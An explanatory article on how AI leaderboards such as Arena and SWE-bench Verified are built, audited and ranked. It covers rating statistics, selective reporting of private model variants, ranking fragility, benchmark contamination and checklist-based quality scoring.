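# Ranking the AI leaderboards, and whether AI judges can do it

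## What does it mean to rank AI leaderboards?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, either by their scores on a set of tasks or by people's votes on their answers. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Leaderboards vary in quality, so researchers and a few services have begun to examine and sometimes rank them.

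Many people act on these tables. NIST, the US standards institute, names evaluators, practitioners, procurers and developers as the audience for its work on benchmark statistics. Developers also compete for the top places, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to score well on a single test, ARC-AGI. Mistaken scores can also cause harm outside the AI industry. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points to medical systems deployed too early and governments that misjudge AI's effect on jobs.

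### Three levels

At the first level, models answer tasks. One example is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models each write an answer, and the visitor votes for the better one.

At the second level, Arena turns the votes into a ranking of models. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a rating of 1,527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

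At the third level, people assess whether that table deserves trust. Evaluating an evaluation in this way is called meta-evaluation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), for instance, studied Arena itself. A meta-evaluation may audit one leaderboard for faults, or score several leaderboards on common criteria and rank them.

An error means something different at each level, so it is useful to keep the levels separate. A model's error is a bad answer, a leaderboard's error is ranking a worse model above a better one, and a meta-evaluation's error is approving a faulty leaderboard or rejecting a sound one. AI can also take part at every level, as the model being tested, the judge of its answers, or the auditor of the leaderboard.

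A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard may draw on one benchmark or on dozens. An arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Hugging Face, which hosts many leaderboards, uses "arena" in much the same way in its *Leaderboards documentation*. An arena like the one above has no fixed questions and no answer key, so an auditor has to look at who votes, which models are paired, and how the site converts votes into ratings.

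### Where the numbers come from

The most common source of scores is an automatic check against a known answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to illustrate the parts of a benchmark. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It gives models grade-school word problems, and a program gives credit when an answer exactly matches the key. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviewed, drawn from conference papers up to 2024, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. Such checks cost little to run and anyone can repeat them, but they need a ground truth, meaning a verdict that everyone accepts as correct, whether it comes from an expert, a proof or code that runs.

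Plenty of useful work has no single right answer. Two data analysis reports, for example, may both reach sound conclusions but differ in clarity, chart quality and practical use (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *DSArena*). For work like this, a leaderboard can collect human votes. Arena asks voters to choose between two answers instead of giving a mark out of ten, because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one marking scheme, but each of them can say which of two answers is better (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Voters can also declare a tie or call both answers bad. Arena counts only votes cast before the models' names appear (*FAQ*), and a model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

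The remaining source is an AI judge, a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Researchers often call the method "LLM-as-a-judge". It takes the place of human raters where those would be too slow or too expensive. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used an AI judge at least in part, against 13.0% that used human ratings. (The shares overlap, since one benchmark can use several methods.)

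### From votes to ratings

Counting votes isn't enough to rank models, because they face different opponents. Winning 60% of contests against weak models may be less impressive than winning half against strong ones. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It assigns each AI model a single positive strength, s, and assumes that model A beats model B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

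Leaderboards usually convert these strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. If A leads B by d points, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is the form that *ArtifactArena* (2026) uses for its tournament among artifacts that AI models built. Take a lead of 70 points. Then d/400 is 0.175, and 10^(−0.175) is about 0.67, so the probability is 1/1.67, or about 60%. That is almost exactly the gap on Arena's text board between Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1,527, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1,458. Read on the Elo scale, those ratings mean that voters would prefer the leader in about six comparisons out of ten and the other model in the remaining four. The seven points between first and second place come to 51%, barely better than a coin toss. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

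To find the ratings, a computer searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, if A wins 60 of 100 contests, the best-fitting lead is 400 × log10(60/40), or about 70 points. With hundreds of models, the computer adjusts all the ratings together, and the results include predictions for pairs that never met. If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, the predicted chance that A beats C is about 69%. This assumes that one number can sum up a model, even one that wins on mathematics and loses on poetry.

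Before adopting this method, Arena used the chess version of Elo, which updates the players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an announcement from the group that launched the site, gives the reasons for the change. Chess players improve or decline, but most language models stay the same after release, and the site has the complete record of votes, so the order of the games need not matter. LMSYS also counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the 60% above is strictly an expected score.

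The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. *ArtifactArena* centres its ratings on 1,000, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) starts from 1,500. Only gaps within one table are meaningful, so a rating of 1,527 on one site can't be compared with a rating of 1,527 on another. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* also uses the same calculation whether a person or an AI judge decides the battles, so two tables can look identical but rest on quite different evidence.

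### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Arena, formerly LMArena, estimates its own reliability by publishing a confidence interval around each rating. It uses these intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the range from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. For example, a model in third place might have one rival clearly above it, and one above and two below whose intervals overlap its own. Its spread would run from second to fifth. More votes narrow the intervals and so shrink the spreads.

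Validity is a different property. A score is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists, who face the same problem with personality tests, call this construct validity. Kearns argues that people want a benchmark to show whether a system can do the mathematics in a tax return, and care little how it does on a particular mathematics test.

A leaderboard can rank models consistently (reliability) without measuring the ability it claims to measure (validity). Suppose one ranks models by "arithmetic ability" using questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The models may come out in the same order each time the test is run. But Bean and colleagues point out that such exams use numbers chosen to be easy to handle by hand, so good results would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

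More data does not fix this sort of fault. With nine million votes, Arena can measure very precisely which answers its voters prefer, but using those votes to judge which answers are correct requires a separate argument that voters prefer correct answers. A leaderboard can also have the opposite fault. Five excellent questions may test exactly the right skill and still be too few to separate two models reliably.

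### Measuring agreement

Much of meta-evaluation consists of comparing one set of verdicts with another, and the appropriate measure depends on what those verdicts look like.

Kendall's tau is a common measure of how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and human voters rank them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. It gives every pair equal weight, so swapping first and second place would also give 0.67, even though that swap matters far more to a buyer who wants only the best model.

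For individual verdicts, such as pass or fail, the obvious measure is the share on which two judges agree. This can flatter them, because some agreement arises by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked how consistently they had sorted Arena's prompts into categories. Repeated runs agreed on 86% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.71, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. The same 86% would give a kappa of only 0.22 if two judges each passed 90% of all answers, because they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

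Scoring an AI auditor, a language model that inspects the benchmark itself for faults, requires another pair of measures. Precision is the share of its findings that are real faults, and recall is the share of the real faults that it finds. If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are defective, and an auditor flags 40 questions, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%. An auditor that flagged every question would have perfect recall but a precision of 5%. Precision is usually easier to measure because a person only has to check the flagged questions, while measuring recall also requires knowing how many faults the auditor missed.

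None of these figures alone can show that a ranking is correct, since two rankings may agree closely only because both reward the same irrelevant feature of an answer.

### Good, or good for a decision

People who ask whether a leaderboard is good often confuse two questions: whether it reliably and validly measures what it is meant to measure, and whether that is what a particular person needs to know.

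Arena heads its text board with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Even if the board ranks models perfectly on everyday chat, a software firm would do better to look at the version that Arena (2026) restricts to software and IT questions, where Gemini 4 Carbon leads by one point instead of seven. Cost can matter more than either margin. By Arena's figures, the median task costs about five cents with Gemini 4 Carbon and one cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A firm that answers millions of routine queries may reasonably choose DeepSeek-V4-Pro at that price, even if it loses six comparisons in ten.

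Jung and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an imagined team is choosing a model for a tutoring app for teenagers. The team drops programming and advanced topics from the rankings, gives extra weight to explanations that suit the audience, and ends up with two candidates. One is stronger in mathematics and physics, while the other is steadier across subjects and better at languages. The team could not have chosen between them by overall rank, because the choice depends on what it wants to teach.

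Conversely, a mediocre leaderboard can be good enough for an undemanding decision. Even if ratings are too noisy to separate first place from second, readers may still be able to rule out a model 200 points below the leader, since under the Elo formula it would be expected to lose about three in four comparisons with the leader. Hugging Face advises readers to consult several leaderboards across a range of tasks and then test the model themselves, which is sensible if they have time.

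A ranking of leaderboards needs to state its purpose, just as a ranking of models needs to state its tasks, because the purpose determines how much validity should count against reliability, freshness or cost. A researcher tracking progress would set those weights differently from a hospital buying software. There is little settled practice to guide the choice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

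## What have audits of leaderboards found?

Without settled standards, most auditors have picked one prominent leaderboard and looked for specific faults in it. They have studied Arena the most, followed by SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. The faults need different remedies. For example, more votes will make a noisy rating more precise, but they won't fix a leaderboard whose entrants publish only their best results.

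### Publishing only the best score

The best-known audit of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It draws on about two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers (the companies and laboratories that submit models). Most of its authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and the paper discloses those submissions.

Its main criticism is of private testing. Arena lets a provider enter an unreleased model under a code name, collect votes on it, and then decide whether to release it. Arena removes these private battles from the data it publishes, so the auditors collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The auditors attributed 27 private variants to Meta and ten to Google. The method is rough, because a model can name the wrong maker. The counts also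 may not reflect an ordinary month, because Meta was about to release Llama 4.

Testing many variants and publishing only the best can raise a score even if the variants are all the same model. Suppose a provider submits ten identical copies. Votes are noisy, so the ten measured ratings scatter around the true one. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the highest of the ten will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true rating. The average is 0.56 for two copies and 2.25 for 50. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 20 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about ten points, so the provider would gain about 15 points by publishing only the best of its ten copies, without improving the model. The Bradley–Terry calculation can't correct for this, because it treats the published rating as if it hadn't been selected for being the highest.

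The auditors entered two pairs of Cohere's Aya Vision models on Arena. Two identical copies of the smaller model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

They also simulated the gain from larger numbers of variants, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The first figure implies that the variants' ratings have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27. The gain depends heavily on this spread, which the auditors had to assume because they had no access to the private scores.

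### Unequal exposure

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that some providers' models appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Frequent appearances benefit a provider because it can collect the prompts that users send to its models. The auditors estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 29.7%.

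To find out whether such data helps, the auditors trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixes containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with an AI judge comparing each answer to one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data brought no general improvement. Repeated prompts may explain part of the gain on ArenaHard, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January.

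Finally, the audit found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users, although its code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of these findings, with mixed success.

One objection was that the audit put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The difference depends largely on whether open-weight models count as open. The paper now gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%, so little of the disagreement remains.

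A more serious dispute is over how much private testing raises a model's score. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the audit's simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread instead of simulating votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for identical models. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents whose ratings are already known, the standard error is about six points. The best of 50 scores would on average be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

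Real variants are not identical, however, and the two sides disagree about what a leaderboard is for. *Feedback on Figure 7* says new votes remove the effect of luck in earlier votes, but not real differences between variants. It argues that if a provider uses Arena to find its best model, the benchmark is working as it should. That is persuasive if "best" means the one Arena's voters like most. But a provider could pick a variant that suits those voters and is no better, or even worse, for anyone else, and new votes would still confirm its high rating.

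In an extreme case, the Llama 4 model that Meta entered on Arena differed from the one it released for download, so anyone who chose Llama 4 by its rank was relying on a different model's score. Arena said in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Arena then added the released version to the leaderboard.

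LMArena also pointed out, correctly, that the two identical Aya Vision copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and their 17-point gap is well within the noise. But the audit argues that a provider with several entries can benefit from noise by picking the one that scored highest, and overlapping intervals don't prevent that.

LMArena replied that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. The auditors saw no private models from academic laboratories. Both accounts can be true, since the policy is of little use to providers who don't know about it. LMArena also said it shows the strongest models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

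Arena's objection to the training experiment is sound. The 112% relative gain was measured on ArenaHard, which uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes. The auditors answer that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In May 2025, LMArena began marking scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, marks the score of every model that was tested anonymously as preliminary, but no longer gives a number of votes. A provider that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired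 models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly asked for a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every variant's score. Arena adopted neither, and providers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena also seems to have become less open with its data. Its May 2025 policy promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, but by 30 April 2026 Arena mentioned only "a fraction of the data".

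### Ranks without a measurable difference

Even if every entrant reports honestly, a leaderboard's data may not support its ranking. SWE-bench Verified is a clear case. Each of its tasks gives an AI agent a real problem report from an open-source Python project. The agent edits the code, and automated tests then check whether the repair works.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the leaderboard as it stood on 30 July 2026. The top two entries had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and six more were within 14 tasks of them. The leaderboard numbered these eight entries from 1 to 8.

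To check whether such differences could be due to chance, Liu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which can compare any two of the agents because they all attempted the same tasks. It leaves out tasks that both agents solved or both failed, since these don't show which agent is better. Exactly one agent succeeded on each remaining task, and if the two are equally good, which one succeeded should be like a coin toss. The test calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one.

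The top two agents solved the same 378 tasks and failed the same 86. Each solved 18 of the remaining 36, so they tied. Among the top thirty, a typical pair of neighbours disagreed on 61 tasks and finished one task apart. As a rule of thumb, a lead is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 times the square root of the number of disagreements, which for 61 is about 15 tasks. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs had a lead that large relative to their disagreements. Even for the most distinct pair, two equally good agents would produce a gap at least as large more than half the time.

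The benchmark can still distinguish between some of the top thirty entries. When Liu and colleagues compared every pair, 194 of the 435 differed significantly, though only 41 did after correcting for the number of comparisons. They suggest publishing tiers instead of ranks. Their method gives three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 entries, or two tiers with the correction. They warn that entries in the same tier aren't necessarily equal, since a larger test might still find a difference.

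The leaders are hard to separate because they mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. All of the top ten solved 285 tasks and none of them solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 tasks could distinguish between them. When Liu and colleagues kept only the tasks that distinguished members of the top twenty, the spread of scores across the top thirty more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 percentage points, but they still could not separate any neighbours in the ranking. They estimated that separating a typical pair of neighbours near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

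The same test does find differences when they are large enough. On the full SWE-bench test set, where entries solve between 0.2% and 52.6% of the 2,294 tasks, it could separate 14 of 23 pairs of neighbouring entries.

The table is also hard to use for choosing a model, because each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points, which is more than three times the spread of the top thirty. The scaffolds may not explain the whole range, because the teams that built them also differed in skill and effort, and some entries were newer than others. Still, a buyer who uses the model without the scaffold may get a very different result.

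The entries date from 2023 to 2025, so these findings are weak evidence about the newest agents. Each entry also comes from a single run. Repeating the runs would add another source of variation and probably make close ranks even less certain.

### How few votes decide first place

Arena has far more data than SWE-bench, but removing very few of its votes can still change which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every possible set would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ratings exactly. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but they may have missed smaller sets that would also change the leader.

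In a public sample of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first. Both votes recorded losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The table gives the results for several leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
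| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was by far the most robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges may be the reason, though it also ranks only six models. Replacing people with AI judges made no consistent difference.

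These are worst-case results and don't measure everyday error, since an accidental loss of data is very unlikely to remove exactly the two most influential votes. Other kinds of close contests are just as sensitive to small removals. In an NBA dataset, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) examined the effects of adding and reversing votes as well as removing them. On the major language-model leaderboards, targeted changes to fewer than 1% of votes could change which model ranked first, but random changes barely affected the order. Even after 30 targeted changes to the Arena sample, Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings was about 0.985. The order as a whole was therefore stable, but it was fragile where two models had almost equal ratings.

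Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which two neighbouring models count as having changed places only if their confidence intervals no longer overlap afterwards. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes to the votes on average, so a few odd votes are less likely to mislead readers who treat overlapping intervals as a tie.

Removing an entire model had much wider effects. Deleting the most influential model in the Arena sample, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, changed the ranks of 28 other models by as many as ten places. A model's rating therefore depends partly on which other models the operator chooses to include.

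### The mix of questions

An arena's ranking also depends on what its visitors ask. Jung and colleagues sorted 135,634 Arena judgments of 53 models, collected between April and July 2025, by the subject of the prompt. About 30% concerned programming and AI. The researchers then ranked the models within each of 53 categories and compared each ranking with the overall one using Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings.

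The correlation was above 0.93 for some categories, such as home maintenance, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three of them reached the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 contests and lost 30. Category rankings are based on fewer votes, so some of the differences from the overall ranking will be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain minimax-m1's record in mathematics.

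Some of the prompts carry little information about quality. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters still chose a winner in 79% of them. Another 205 were questions about how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

Jung and colleagues also tested whether voters prefer correct answers. They used 2,143 mathematics prompts that had definite answers and on which two AI models agreed on whether each response was correct. In 23% of these, one response was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time, well above chance. When both responses were right, voters still picked a winner in 56% of cases, perhaps because they preferred one style of explanation. These results depend on AI graders, although requiring two of them to agree should have removed many of their mistakes.

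The mix of prompts also changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian could rise in the rankings just because more people were writing prompts in Russian.

This makes retiring models a bigger problem. A retired model keeps its old votes but gets no new ones, so its rating reflects the questions people used to ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated four models and two kinds of task, and shifted the mix from one kind to the other halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final order of all four. Arena adjusts its calculation for unequal exposure, but the adjustment can't supply the results of battles that never took place. The simulation shows how retiring models could distort the rankings, but the size of the effect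 on the real leaderboard is unknown.

Arena's separate tables for different subjects are a partial remedy, at the cost of fewer votes and wider confidence intervals.

### When a benchmark wears out

A benchmark can also stop being useful. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct faults in the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

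One reason was faulty tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting it. It chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. Most of the faulty tasks had tests so narrow that they rejected correct repairs. In one case, the tests required a function with a specific name that the task description never mentioned. Other tests were too broad and checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

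The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had found difficult, and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. A score of 80.9% leaves only about 95 tasks unsolved. A model near the top therefore has little room to improve by writing better code.

The other reason was contamination, which means that a model was trained on the test material. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software, which contained a detail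 that the hidden tests required.

Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, a programmer who hasn't seen the original fix can't guess the name, but a model that remembers the fix can supply it. A higher score on such tasks may reflect better memory rather than greater skill.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. They found that the top ten agents did no better on older tasks than on newer ones, though one might expect them to if they had memorised the older ones. This evidence is weak because the original benchmark came out in 2023, so recent models could have seen all its tasks. Liu and colleagues also found that most of the tasks all ten agents failed were ones human reviewers had expected to take longer, which suggests that difficulty explains part of the failure. But a task can be both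 difficult and faulty, and OpenAI's engineers inspected the tests directly.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination, though still some. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Any favourable audit of a benchmark therefore needs a date, since a benchmark can become less reliable even if its tasks stay the same.

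### What outsiders can check

Liu and colleagues used the results SWE-bench publishes for each entry on every task, so anyone can repeat their paired tests without running any models. Checking an arena for fragility requires the individual votes and the names of the models, and studying its mix of questions also requires the prompts. Arena has released samples that include all of these. Outsiders can find faulty tests by reading public tasks, but this takes many hours of expert work.

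Contamination is harder for outsiders to establish because only the developer can search the training data. If a model reproduces a solution verbatim, the solution was almost certainly in its training data, but failing to reproduce it doesn't rule that out.

Selective reporting is the hardest problem to check, because the evidence is unpublished results. An auditor would need to know how many variants each provider tested, what they scored and which ones it withdrew. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated the number of variants by monitoring the live site, but could not obtain their scores. It also did not investigate fraudulent voting, because Arena removes suspicious votes before releasing data. Arena could do much to settle the argument over private testing by publishing every variant's score and vote count.

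## Who already ranks leaderboards, and by what standard?

Most audits have looked closely at one leaderboard. A person choosing among hundreds needs something quicker, and a few services and research groups now compare many leaderboards or benchmarks at once. Their standards differ widely, so a leaderboard can do well under one and badly under another.

Some services only help people find leaderboards. Hugging Face's *Find a leaderboard* lets visitors browse by category or show only arenas. The online list *awesome foundation model leaderboards* admits only actively maintained leaderboards that cover large AI models, but these criteria don't help readers decide which of them to trust.

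### Popularity

The *Leaderboard of Leaderboards*, a page on Hugging Face, ranks AI leaderboards by total likes or by Hugging Face's trending score, which reflects recent attention, depending on which the visitor chooses. Nine filters narrow the list by field. The page's operator, the account mayafree, presents it as a way to learn which leaderboards the community "actually trusts" and treats likes as a sign of "lasting credibility".

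Likes are weak evidence that a leaderboard is good. A user may like one because it covers an interesting subject or has a good design, without checking its questions. Likes also accumulate, which favours older pages. Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025, for example, but the likes from its active years still count. Trending scores instead favour whatever is new or well promoted. With either measure, a high ranking can reinforce itself because it brings more visitors.

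*Why Popular Doesn't Mean Practical* (Wolf, 2025) examined more than 23,000 models and 6,000 datasets from 100 organisations on Hugging Face, and found that high community engagement did not reliably go with practical use. Popularity still has some value for a leaderboard, because it attracts more entrants and more people who might notice a mistake. It is a reasonable way to draw up a list of candidate leaderboards, but it can't show that any of them is valid or reliable.

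The announcement promises "no editorial curation" but recommends three closely connected projects, FINAL Bench, Smol AI WorldCup and ALL Bench, which raises the question of who benefits. Smol AI WorldCup ranks small language models. Ginigen.ai developed it with the FINAL Bench research team and integrated it with ALL Bench, according to the article *Smol AI WorldCup* (2026). ALL Bench belongs to the FINAL-Bench account on Hugging Face, and a copy of it, arudradey's *all-bench-leaderboard*, shows that the user SeaWolf-AI worked on ALL Bench's files. SeaWolf-AI is the username of VIDRAFT_LAB, whose profile lists FINAL_Bench among its organisations. VIDRAFT, a Korean AI startup, has also published work under the FINAL-Bench name, including *AX-Ray, Finding Causal-Leakage Defects in Two General-Purpose Public Models* (2026).

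The evidence that mayafree belongs to the same group is weaker. The account tagged one of its other posts "#vidraft", and its activity page includes posts promoting all three projects. This suggests an association with VIDRAFT but doesn't establish common ownership. In any case, readers who take the announcement for a neutral guide would want to know that the three recommended projects are related, which it doesn't mention.

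### Checklists

A more demanding approach is to read a benchmark's documentation and score the benchmark against a list of good practices. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance, and found large differences in quality. Most did not report the statistical significance of their results or make those results easy for other researchers to replicate.

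Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, adapted the idea to medicine. Their checklist, MedCheck, also has 46 criteria, which cover five phases of a benchmark's life, from design to long-term governance. A benchmark gets 0 for a criterion it doesn't meet, 1 for one it partly meets and 2 for one it fully meets. Some criteria could apply to any benchmark, such as whether the evaluation software is easy to install, while others are specific to medicine, such as whether the benchmark follows recognised systems for coding diseases.

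Chen and colleagues scored 56 medical benchmarks. Nearly all (98%) defined their general objectives, but 49 did not adequately address contamination. Thirty-one had no clear process for auditing the data or having experts review it, and 28 followed no formal medical standard. Nineteen measured only one thing, usually accuracy. A hospital could learn from an accuracy-only benchmark how often a model answers exam questions correctly, but not whether it expresses uncertainty when it should.

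People did not do all of this scoring themselves. A language model read each benchmark's paper and documentation and proposed scores, which three language-technology researchers with experience in clinical informatics then reviewed and adjusted. They settled disagreements by discussion. This saves time, but reviewers who see a proposed score first may be drawn towards it. Any agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who had each started from a blank form. (Another checklist, MEQA, also leaves part of the scoring to AI.)

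Checklists are good at finding omissions. If a benchmark's makers never mention contamination, a reader can find that out in an afternoon and tell them exactly what to add. It is much harder to tell from documents whether the makers did the work well. SWE-bench Verified would have earned full marks for expert review, but OpenAI later found serious faults in many of its tasks. Conversely, because Chen and colleagues used only public material, a team that checked its data carefully but never wrote about it would lose points.

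When a checklist combines its criteria into an overall score, a benchmark's good installation instructions can offset its contaminated questions. The per-criterion results are more useful than the total to anyone with a particular concern.

### The risk of a wrong decision

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to weight the criteria by how much harm each fault could do. Their system, BenchRisk, draws on the risk assessments that engineers and security specialists use. It assesses how a benchmark could lead someone to a wrong conclusion about a model, and what the benchmark's makers have done to prevent that. They worked through 26 benchmarks and compiled 57 "failure modes" and 196 ways of mitigating them.

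They gave each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1, based on expert judgment. A severity above 0.75 means that the failure could make the benchmark useless. Every failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1, the worst case, and each mitigation reduces the severity or the likelihood by a set proportion. The remaining risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, and the benchmark earns points equal to the risk it has removed:

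points = starting severity × 1 − remaining severity × remaining likelihood

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, shows how this works. One failure mode, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust their models until the score improves. AILuminate restricts evaluation on demand, which BenchRisk credits with cutting the likelihood by 70%. This lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3), and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns no points for this failure mode.

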